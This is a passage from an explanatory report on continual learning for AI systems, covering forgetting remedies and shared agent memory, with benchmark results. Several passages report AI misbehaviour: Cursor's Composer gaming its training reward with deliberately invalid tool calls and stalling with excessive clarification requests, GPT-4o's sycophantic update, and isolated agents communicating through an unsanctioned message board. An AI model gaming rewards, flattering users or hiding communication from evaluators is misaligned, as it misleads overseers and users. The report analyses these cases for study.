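Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of success, a real attempt gets −0.6 on average, while a discarded one has no effect on training. Training never rewarded the invalid calls, but it presumably made Composer's other responses to hard tasks less likely, which left invalid calls as the main alternative. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls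 in the data as negative examples.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking for clarification is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward; otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

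Simulated training has similar problems. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that began to put long chains of reasoning into code comments, and one that stopped using any tool except the terminal. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier but also harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. People who need working code will complain, so each attempt amounts to a bug report. This is plausible, but Cursor's staff still had to rewrite the rule in both cases. The argument also assumes that users dislike the habit.

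### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that users liked at first. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning so eager to please that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

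OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Cursor measures whether an edit is still in the code later on, which is probably harder for a model to influence through flattery.

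The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the instances share weights, the update had spread the unwanted behavior to all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o instances in about two days.

Reverting to an earlier checkpoint avoids having to remove one harmful pattern from the weights, but it also discards everything useful in the update. A habit that built up over hundreds of small updates would be even harder to undo, since there might be no obvious last good version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns continually from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. If training rewards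 user satisfaction, the assistant will gradually refuse less, though nobody has attacked it, and the results of safety tests done before its release will no longer reflect its behavior. Malicious users could also try to plant a backdoor, as Dwarkesh Patel warns in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

### Waiting for the next model

Most developers update their models much less often than Cursor does. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its release in May 2024. Between updates, developers tend to correct mistakes outside the weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the usual result, in which someone patches the prompt and closes the ticket, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back.

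Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, is an example of the slower route. Cursor, which trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, says the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering a wide range of users' interactions with code and tools. According to AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium*, Musk announced in late May 2026 that a model with Cursor data had finished its main training, with fine-tuning under way and reinforcement learning still to come. This was apparently Grok 4.5 under its working name. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release on July 8. The newest sessions in the main training data were therefore about six weeks old when users got the model, and most were probably much older. Composer could go through about 200 of its five-hour cycles in six weeks.

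The slower route can carry more of each session, because a model that learns to predict its text also learns from the error logs and the final diagnosis. But trillions of other tokens still dilute a diagnosis that appears in only one session.

A company may also delay releasing a finished model. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. He argues that if models learned mainly from deployment, a company would lose four months of experience through such a delay, so companies would feel pressure to release their best models sooner.

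Some people at the leading laboratories expect the wait to shrink. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks continual learning will be less difficult than it seems, and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved in 2026. In the second half of that year, general-purpose models such as Grok 4.5 still came out as separate, named releases. Patel, writing after the release of Mythos, treats a base model that learns daily from millions of sessions as something still to come. He expects giving each customer separately updated weights to be easier than combining those versions into one model, though he thinks developers will eventually manage both.

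## Why new training damages old abilities

A model that learned from each day's sessions would need *continual learning*, which means gaining lasting knowledge from a sequence of experiences without losing earlier abilities. Ordinary training often fails at this because the weights it changes for a new task may also support an old one.

### One weight and two tasks

Suppose two tasks share a single weight, w. The error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A moves w to 1, where A's error is 0 and B's is 4. Training on B then moves w to 3, which lowers B's error to 0 and raises A's to 4. Nothing prevents the rise in A's error, because the training program now calculates its gradients from B's data alone.

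If the developer mixes examples of both tasks, w settles at 2, with an error of 1 on each. Mixing in old data, called *replay*, is a common remedy. But *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the more a model has learned, the more data there is to replay.

Larger networks have more room for weights that suit both old and new tasks, but training on a new task doesn't necessarily find them. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its error is (a − 1)² on task A and (a + b − 3)² on task B. After training on A, a = 1 and b = 0. Training on B then raises both weights by 1, which reduces the error on B to 0 but increases the error on A from 0 to 1. Keeping a at 1 and raising b to 2 would have made both errors 0.

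*Elastic weight consolidation* tries to find such solutions. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added a penalty to the new task's error:

L = L_B + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

θ_i* is the value of weight i after training on A, F_i measures how sharply A's error rises when that weight moves, and λ sets the importance of the old task. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, stiffer where A depends on it more. In the two-weight example, F is 2 for a and 0 for b, so a stays at 1 and b moves freely to 2.

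With only one weight, the penalty leads to a compromise between A and B, and the best value is w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). If λ is 3, w stops at 1.5, leaving an error of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. When old and new skills need the same weights, the penalty protects the old skills but makes the model learn the new ones less well. It also requires two extra numbers for every weight, θ_i* and F_i.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the elastic penalty on a small network that read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally left the network too little freedom to learn the second task, but with the elastic penalty it learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting and slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

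### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, which is called *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses. They tested each network only on its current task, so forgetting could not lower the score. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, and sometimes worse.

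In such networks, many units go dormant or become near-copies of one another. The researchers' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, occasionally gives the least-used units new random weights. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, and the network remained able to learn. An elastic penalty would presumably not help with this problem, since it makes weights harder to change.

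### An assistant that studied company documents

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the documents, either alone or mixed with chat responses that Qwen3-8B had written itself. They then used on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

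| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored four of the six points that the 70/30 model had lost in following instructions. The model's recall of the documents also improved, although the distillation prompts were unrelated to them. The researchers suggest alternating between the two kinds of training, so that a model learns new material and then recovers its old behaviour. They don't report trying distillation on the documents-only model, which had lost 40 points. Training a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights didn't prevent forgetting, and the model learned less.

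Even training a model on its own writing can damage its abilities. Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after it was fine-tuned on responses it had produced. The proposed explanation is that any finite batch of responses differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so the first updates change the model a little. From then on, it is training on the output of the original model, which now differs from it.

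### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model write new attempts as it changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight language model and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model. When both methods reached the same score on a new task, reinforcement learning had damaged old abilities much less.

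The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and new models' outputs *on the new task*. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. A measure of weight changes that used F, as the elastic penalty does, explained only 58% in the image network.

The image task shows why reinforcement learning has an advantage. The network had to classify digits as even or odd, and for an even digit, any even number counted as a correct label. A network that labels a 4 as 4 is already right, so rewards don't push it to change. But fine-tuning it to label every even digit 0, for example, would force a large and unnecessary change. When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the least change, fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They don't know whether the pattern holds for the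 largest models.

Rewards are a poor way to teach facts, however. *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning* (SDFT) uses worked examples instead. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*:

1. The student answers a prompt without help.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, gets the prompt and an expert's worked example in its context.
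3. The teacher calculates its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

This resembles Cursor's training with hints, but uses a full demonstration instead of a hint. On a test of choosing the right software tool, giving the model the demonstration raised its accuracy from 42% to 100%. Yet the KL divergence between this teacher's outputs and the original model's was only about half that of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

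The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on three tasks. Each cell gives the score on the new task, then the average on six tests of older abilities:

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then Thinking Machines' repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
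| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

When one model learned the three tasks in turn, SDFT preserved each skill while the model learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began.

The method also taught facts. The test used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model knew nothing about. With the right article in its context, the model answered 91% of questions fully correctly. Measured against that ceiling, SDFT had a fidelity of 0.98, compared with 0.88 for fine-tuning on questions and answers and 0.10 for continued pretraining on the articles. Including a document in the training text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use its contents.

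SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. In at least some of the tasks, the demonstrations came from experts or were checked for correct answers. The researchers leave learning from noisy examples and users' conversations to future work, though deployed instances mostly produce that kind of material.

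*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that treats a chain of reasoning as a path through a graph. In this model, self-distillation changes only a few points on the graph, while ordinary fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero if they conflict with the new task.

### Changing only some of the weights

Lin and colleagues tried to keep new facts away from the weights that old ones depend on. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. Their method, *sparse memory fine-tuning*, updates the slots that score highest on

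(slot's share of lookups in this batch) · log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot used in every batch scores zero, so training does not change it. It may well handle something general, such as grammar.

The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, changing at most 500 slots per step. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when the researchers trained low-rank adapters and 89% when they trained all the weights. Those two methods used a different optimiser, but sparse updates still caused less forgetting when every method used the same one.

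This model had its memory table from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such tables to already trained models and also reports little forgetting. Neither paper shows that the method can teach a complex skill such as programming. Lin and colleagues list such skills and larger models as next steps.

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a design called Hope, in which blocks of weights update at different rates. If a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it. The researchers adapted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained others from scratch with up to 1.3 billion. In one test, a model studied two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model lost almost all the benefit of its study material. A version with three extra levels of memory translated nearly as well as an ordinary model that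 had studied each language separately. But one variant resets its faster blocks when the context ends, so whatever those blocks had learned would not carry over to the next session.

### Is scale enough?

Some researchers think that large models have already overcome much of the problem. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that language models go through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on very different data. If each stage wiped out the previous one, the process wouldn't work. New training interferes less with old abilities in larger networks, partly because the gradients for different tasks overlap less. Pretraining also reduces this interference. Knowledge that seems lost is often still in the network, and a little retraining can recover it.

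According to the post, some interference remains, but making learning cumulative is a bigger problem. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster. Language models can often learn a new task from their context, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later work.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the plasticity study, founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The plasticity study doesn't establish this, because it tested whether networks could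 still learn, not whether they remembered earlier tasks.

Neither side thinks forgetting is unavoidable, but they disagree about whether ordinary training methods, applied to large enough models, can keep working as updates accumulate. The success of language models is evidence that these methods can work over a handful of training stages, which developers arrange carefully and can mix with older data. Dohare and colleagues found severe problems over hundreds or thousands of tasks, but they used small networks and say that a short series of tasks may cause no loss of plasticity. In one of their tests, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some.

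The remedies described here have worked on language models with up to 14 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of the largest. Cursor's frequent updates improved a larger model, Composer, but Composer specialises in coding. None of this evidence shows that a leading general-purpose model could learn months of unrelated discoveries without damage to its other abilities.

### Separate weights for each user

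A developer could instead give each user a personal copy of the model, so that one customer's lessons couldn't damage another's. This would be expensive to run. How fast chips can read weights from memory usually limits how fast a model writes, so servers handle many users together. They can read the weights once and calculate the next token for 100 people. With 100 personal copies of a trillion-weight model, the servers would have to hold 200 terabytes of weights and, if the model uses all its weights for every token, read all 200 terabytes to produce the same 100 tokens.

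Personal adapters need much less storage because users can still share the main weights. At 0.4% of the model's size, an adapter would take up 8 gigabytes, or 0.8 terabytes for 100 users. Sparse memory updates could be smaller still. In Lin and colleagues' model, 500 slots, each holding 1,024 16-bit numbers, take up about a megabyte in total.

Testing is harder to share across personal versions of a model. Training on harmless company documents lowered the instruction-following score of Thinking Machines' model by 40 points, so a developer would need to check each version for similar damage. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists updating weights differently for each user as a practical obstacle, but predicts that this will get easier as smaller models become more capable.

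Personal weights would also limit the reach of each discovery to one user's instances, unless the developer found a way to combine the copies.

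## Written notes, skill files and shared memory stores

An instance can also pass on a discovery by writing it down. This doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage old abilities, but a note can do harm if it is out of date or was written for a different kind of task.

### The life of a note

GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, describes a memory shared by the agents in its Copilot product. One agent writes code, another reviews it, and a third works from the programmer's command line.

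In GitHub's example, the reviewing agent looks at a change by an experienced programmer, who has updated a version number in the code that customers use to connect to a service, in the server's code and in the documentation. The agent infers that the numbers must always match, and calls a tool that stores this note:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | API version synchronization |
| Fact | The version must match in the client code, the server code and the documentation |
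| Citations | The file and line number of each of the three version numbers |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the connection or cause subtle bugs |

When any Copilot agent starts a new session on the same program, the software adds the most recent notes to its prompt. An agent about to change the server's version number then sees from a note that two other files need the same change. Its instructions tell it to open the cited lines before relying on the note. If the lines support the note, the agent saves it again with a new date. If they have disappeared or contradict the note, the agent saves a corrected version. Since the software loads only the most recent notes, a note that no agent renews should eventually stop appearing in prompts, even if no one deletes it.

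GitHub considered a separate service to merge duplicates and remove old notes, but judged it too complex and expensive. Agents would still have had to check each note when they read it, because a note may describe a version of the program that its developers later abandoned. The check is quick because reading three lines in three files takes almost no time, even if discovering that they depend on one another is hard.

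This system would suit the diagnosis of the failing test suite, because a note could cite the lines where the two tests write to the same record. If someone later gave each test its own record, the next agent to check those lines would see that the note was out of date. The system would be less suited to a note that a supplier's server tends to fail on Monday mornings, because there is no line of code to cite.

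GitHub tested the check by planting false notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents caught the contradictions in every case and corrected the notes. However, those are the faults the check looks for, and a hasty generalisation with accurate citations would be harder to catch.

In an A/B test, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it didn't, cutting the share left unmerged by about two fifths. The effect on code review was smaller, with positive feedback on the agent's comments rising from 75% to 77%.

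Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that can hold more than code. Claude Managed Agents is a service on which companies run their own agents. Its memory stores consist of ordinary files, which an agent searches and edits with the same commands it uses for any other file. Several agents can work in one store at the same time without overwriting one another's changes, and a developer can give some of them read-only access.

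A log records which agent and session each change came from, and developers can restore an earlier version. If one agent records a mistake and others pick it up, someone can trace and remove it. But Anthropic does not describe any automatic check of each note before other agents use it.

Customers report large benefits. The online retailer Rakuten credits the memory with 97% fewer errors on first attempts, and Wisedocs, which verifies documents, credits it with a 30% increase in speed. Anthropic doesn't explain how the customers measured these gains, and a customer with disappointing results would be unlikely to appear on the page.

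### Notes compared with a full history

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested memory under more controlled conditions. They built six tasks, each a sequence of related problems with a hidden regularity that a model could not know from its training:

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 faults in two open-source programs | Where the relevant code and tests are |
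| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones |
| Cohort Studies | 20 sets of patient data on an invented disease | Which traits predict survival |
| Database Exploration | 40 questions about product reviews | What the cryptic table and column names mean |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed habits |
| Sales Prediction | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | Growth rates and the effect of prices |

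In Database Exploration, for example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 trial queries before it answers each question. A correct answer after q queries earns 1 − q/15 points and a wrong one earns nothing, so a system that remembers how the database works can score higher by using fewer queries. After 20 questions the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes false.

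A strong model may do well on such tasks without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every problem, and calculated

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward with experience, r₀ is the average reward without it, and r_max is the highest possible. In Database Exploration, Claude Code running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.1 of 40 points with experience and 8.2 without, a gain of 13.9/31.8, or 44%.

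The formula resembles the one for fidelity, but its upper limit is a perfect score, which may be impossible to reach. In Database Exploration, a perfect score would require 40 correct answers without any trial queries, even on the first question. A gain of 25% is therefore more than 25% of what a system could actually have learned.

The simplest system keeps its whole history in context. The *notepad* has the model update its own notes at every turn and inserts them at the next. *Mem0* extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while *ACE* maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem. Codex is OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, and it also condenses a conversation that fills the context. These are the average gains over the six tasks for the three models that ran both with a full history and with a notepad:

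| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13 |
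| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems designed to manage memory. The best evidence is the difference between 25.4% and 18.2% for the same model, which is larger than the margins of error. But Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than it with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The recalculated figures on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, weaken the conclusion further. Claude Code ties with the full history at 24.1%, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 scores 22.4% against 18.9% for the full history. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still had the original 12 systems, none of which used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April.

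The value of notes also varied greatly from task to task. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad had the largest gain of any system in Sales Prediction, but in Database Exploration it gained less than half as much as the full history. In poker, the model won only 115 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) with its notes, compared with 317 when it started every hand afresh and 340 with the full history. The opponents change several times during the task, so the notes may have led the model to use a strategy that suited an earlier opponent.

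Agents also failed to use information they had. In Cohort Studies, each dataset leaves out some of the patients' traits, so the system has to fill the gaps from earlier datasets. By the fifteenth dataset, one agent had already seen data that covered missing traits, but it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply to the current study and gave the same estimate for all of them.

Another agent gave too much weight to its latest result. It concluded from one round of Sales Prediction that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, then forecast no growth for five years. One round later, it forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same product.

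*SCLATE* (2026) reports more favourable results for memory. In 30 simulated workdays with ten models, every agent with a memory did better than the same agent without one. However, adding a specialised memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered its score in 11 of 50 cases. These results are compatible with those of Asawa and colleagues, since notes can be better than nothing and still worse than the full record.

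*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measures learning by varying the tasks as well as the memory. Some task sequences are designed so that a partial solution, piece of evidence or procedure from an early task is useful in a later one, while others don't guarantee this. If an agent improves much more on the sequences with reusable material, its memory is probably carrying that material forward. The tasks cover coding, research and reasoning, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). Continual Learning Bench shows how much experience helps a system in six varied settings, while AgentCL makes it easier to trace what the system reused.

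Continual Learning Bench is also limited as evidence about sharing because it tests one system on a sequence of at most 120 problems. No context window would hold all the transcripts of a thousand instances working in parallel, so they could not use the method that did best and would have to select and condense instead.

### Instruction files and self-written skills

A project's instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, applies to every session. A *skill file* contains instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of task. A coding agent loads it only when it seems relevant.

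Controlled tests suggest that the effect of these files depends on who writes them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared coding agents with and without instruction files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by about 4%, while model-written files lowered it by about 3%. Both kinds increased costs by roughly a fifth. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more than the task required.

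*SkillsBench* (2026) found a larger difference. Skill files prepared by people raised the average success rate by 16 percentage points, while files that models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average. But the models wrote their files before attempting the task, so they could record only what they already knew. The result is therefore weak evidence against skills that an agent writes after learning from its work.

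*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested skills of that kind. A coding agent repaired programs in 12 rounds, proposing skills and storing only those that passed a test. The agent scored 0.713 when it retrieved skills from a common store for every kind of task, and 0.816 when it retrieved only skills from the current family of tasks. The proposals and the decisions about which to accept were the same in both cases.

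In a larger set of 27 randomised sequences, the separate stores scored 0.063 higher than the common one and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. The common store therefore did slightly worse than the agent that never updated. Every skill in it had passed its test, but a correct skill can still mislead an agent that is doing a different task.

Real tasks don't always come labeled by family. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) studies software that has to work out which tasks should share a memory. The paper uses newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a mix of tasks that includes Sales Prediction and Codebase Adaptation.

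Notes can also deteriorate as an agent revises them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that lessons a model kept updating as new tasks arrived led to scores 17 to 38 points lower than lessons drawn from all the tasks at once. If each revision starts from the last summary, any detail dropped along the way is probably permanently lost, much as rare knowledge disappears when each model trains on its predecessor's text.

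*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) warns that users may not notice the decline, because an agent can keep answering fluently after its memory has lost the exact figure that matters. Keeping the original records alongside the summary would at least make the figure recoverable.

### What agents should share

Agents sometimes share notes without permission. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in a July evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

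Researchers have been testing deliberate sharing for several years. In *StreamBench* (2024), several models took turns answering questions and stored their answers in a common memory. They did better than the average of the same models working alone. Newer designs control more carefully what goes into the common memory and what each agent takes out.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates procedures from preferences. One employee's agent may have found a good way to structure a program, which others can use, but that employee's rules for naming variables may be wrong for a colleague. The paper's system, ShareMem, puts the procedure in a common pool with a reminder of which preferences to look up. The receiving agent then finds those preferences in its own user's memory.

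On a web-navigation test with four different models, agents using ShareMem completed 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more of the steps correctly than agents that used only their own user's history. The test favoured sharing because the agents' own histories contained nothing about the websites it used. On a coding test with no such restriction, the advantage ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points.

The researchers also let agents see other users' preferences, labeled as hints that carried no authority. Compared with purely local memory, this lowered Gemma 4's score on the coding test from 56.2 to 50.1 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 68.1 to 63.0, while Qwen 3.6's rose by one point. The label evidently didn't stop some models from following the wrong user's rules.

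MemCo, the system that Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, describe, makes a similar division between places and procedures. In a simulated household, the location of a kettle stays in the memory of the agent that found it, while the rule that one fills a kettle before heating it can go into the common store. But first the rule needs enough evidence. MemCo counts the episodes that support or contradict it and calculates a cautious estimate of its success rate, the *Wilson lower bound*. For a rule with n supporting episodes and no contradictions, this is

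n / (n + 2.71)

The threshold for entering the common store is 0.35. A rule that has worked once scores 0.27 and stays local, while one that has worked twice without failing scores 0.42 and goes in. MemCo removes a rule from the store if later failures push its score below the threshold.

With the memory system, agents using Qwen3-32B completed 97.5% of household tasks in layouts they hadn't seen, compared with 79.7% without a memory and 87.2% with the best rival system. Most of the benefit in new layouts came from the shared store. In a separate comparison, agents with only the shared store completed 97.1% of these tasks, while agents with only their own memory completed 89.6%.

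How an agent used the stores mattered as much as what they contained. MemCo normally selects notes that match the agent's situation, goal and progress. When the researchers instead gave the agent a fixed five notes from each store, success fell by 11 points in familiar layouts and 16 points in new ones, even though the agent had more notes. The drop in new layouts cancelled nearly all the benefit of having a memory there.

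### Ranking notes by results

XferAgent, from Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, also keeps a local and a common store, but it judges each note by what happened when other agents used it:

score = (z + κu) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of tasks in which other agents had the note in their prompt, z is the sum of their results on those tasks, u is a starting estimate and κ is the weight of that estimate. If u is 0.5 and κ is 2, a note that accompanied one success in one task scores 0.67, and one that accompanied 18 successes in 20 tasks scores 0.86. The agent combines this score with the note's similarity to the task. Every note in the prompt gets equal credit, so a useless note's score can rise when it appears alongside a good one.

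On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% correctly without any memory. With each of five rival memory systems it scored lower, from 41.9% to 47.5%. With XferAgent it scored 52.2%. When XferAgent's ranking by results was removed, the score fell to 48.2%, the same as with no memory, so the stored experience apparently helped only when the system could identify which notes had worked.

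Removing the common store lowered the score to 46.8%, and removing the local one lowered it to 50.8%, so other agents' experience was more useful here than an agent's own. But the differences are small, and chance may account for part of them. XferAgent answered 12 more questions correctly, out of 301, than an agent with no memory. On a smaller set of 45 questions, changing a setting that did not affect which notes the agents received still moved accuracy by as much as 11 points.

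*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores records of successful work instead of lessons drawn from them. The system cuts each record into short stretches. It indexes each stretch by the task, the last few steps and what the agent could see at that moment, and stores the steps that followed. An agent halfway through a task can then look up what another agent did next in a similar position. A second program learns to rank the results by how much each one improves an agent's performance compared with working without it.

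They tested this in simulated households and on websites, with 34 agents that drew on the work of 35 to 37 others. The agents succeeded more often and needed fewer steps, and both weaker and stronger ones benefited. In the household test, however, 98.6% of the stored stretches came from only three models, before the large population of agents began to contribute. The population supplied more than half of the stretches in the website test, which is therefore better evidence that many different agents can learn from one another.

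### When another system rewrites the notes

Sharing notes is riskier when other agents can revise them as well as read them. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EpiCon* with two *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. The harnesses, Codex and one from DeepSeek, both ran Qwen3.8-27B. EpiCon stores each lesson with the parts of images that support it, groups the lessons in a tree, and summarises related ones into rules.

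Simply reading another system's notes usually helped. DeepSeek's harness averaged 4.2 points higher over 11 tests with notes that Codex had built, and Codex running Google's Gemma 4 scored 3.2 points higher with notes that Codex had built while running Qwen.

For the test of revision, each harness built a bank of notes from 1,000 questions. The other harness then used and revised the bank on another 1,000, and the original owner took the tests again:

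| Test | Codex, own bank | Codex, revised bank | DeepSeek, own bank | DeepSeek, revised bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParseBench (extracting document contents) | 63.4 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 65.9 |
| MP-DocVQA (questions on long documents) | 66.1 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| MATH-Vision (mathematics with pictures) | 45.2 | 45.4 | 56.6 | 53.4 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 53.5 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 56.6 |

Codex was stronger than DeepSeek on ParseBench. Its score fell by 4.5 points after DeepSeek's harness revised Codex's notes, while DeepSeek's score rose by 13.6 points after Codex revised DeepSeek's notes. So a system may do worse at a task after accepting revisions from a system that is weaker at it.

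The higher averages are less impressive than they look. The revised banks contained lessons from twice as many questions, and Zeng and colleagues didn't compare them with banks that the original owner extended alone. Well over half of Codex's average improvement came from MP-DocVQA. Codex scored 79.5 on that test with no memory, so the revision mostly reversed a drop caused by Codex's own notes.

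How the lessons were organised also made a large difference. On ParseBench, Codex scored 57.1 without a memory, 52.2 with a plain list of lessons and 67.3 when EpiCon arranged lessons from the same questions in a tree.

### How many instances can share a store?

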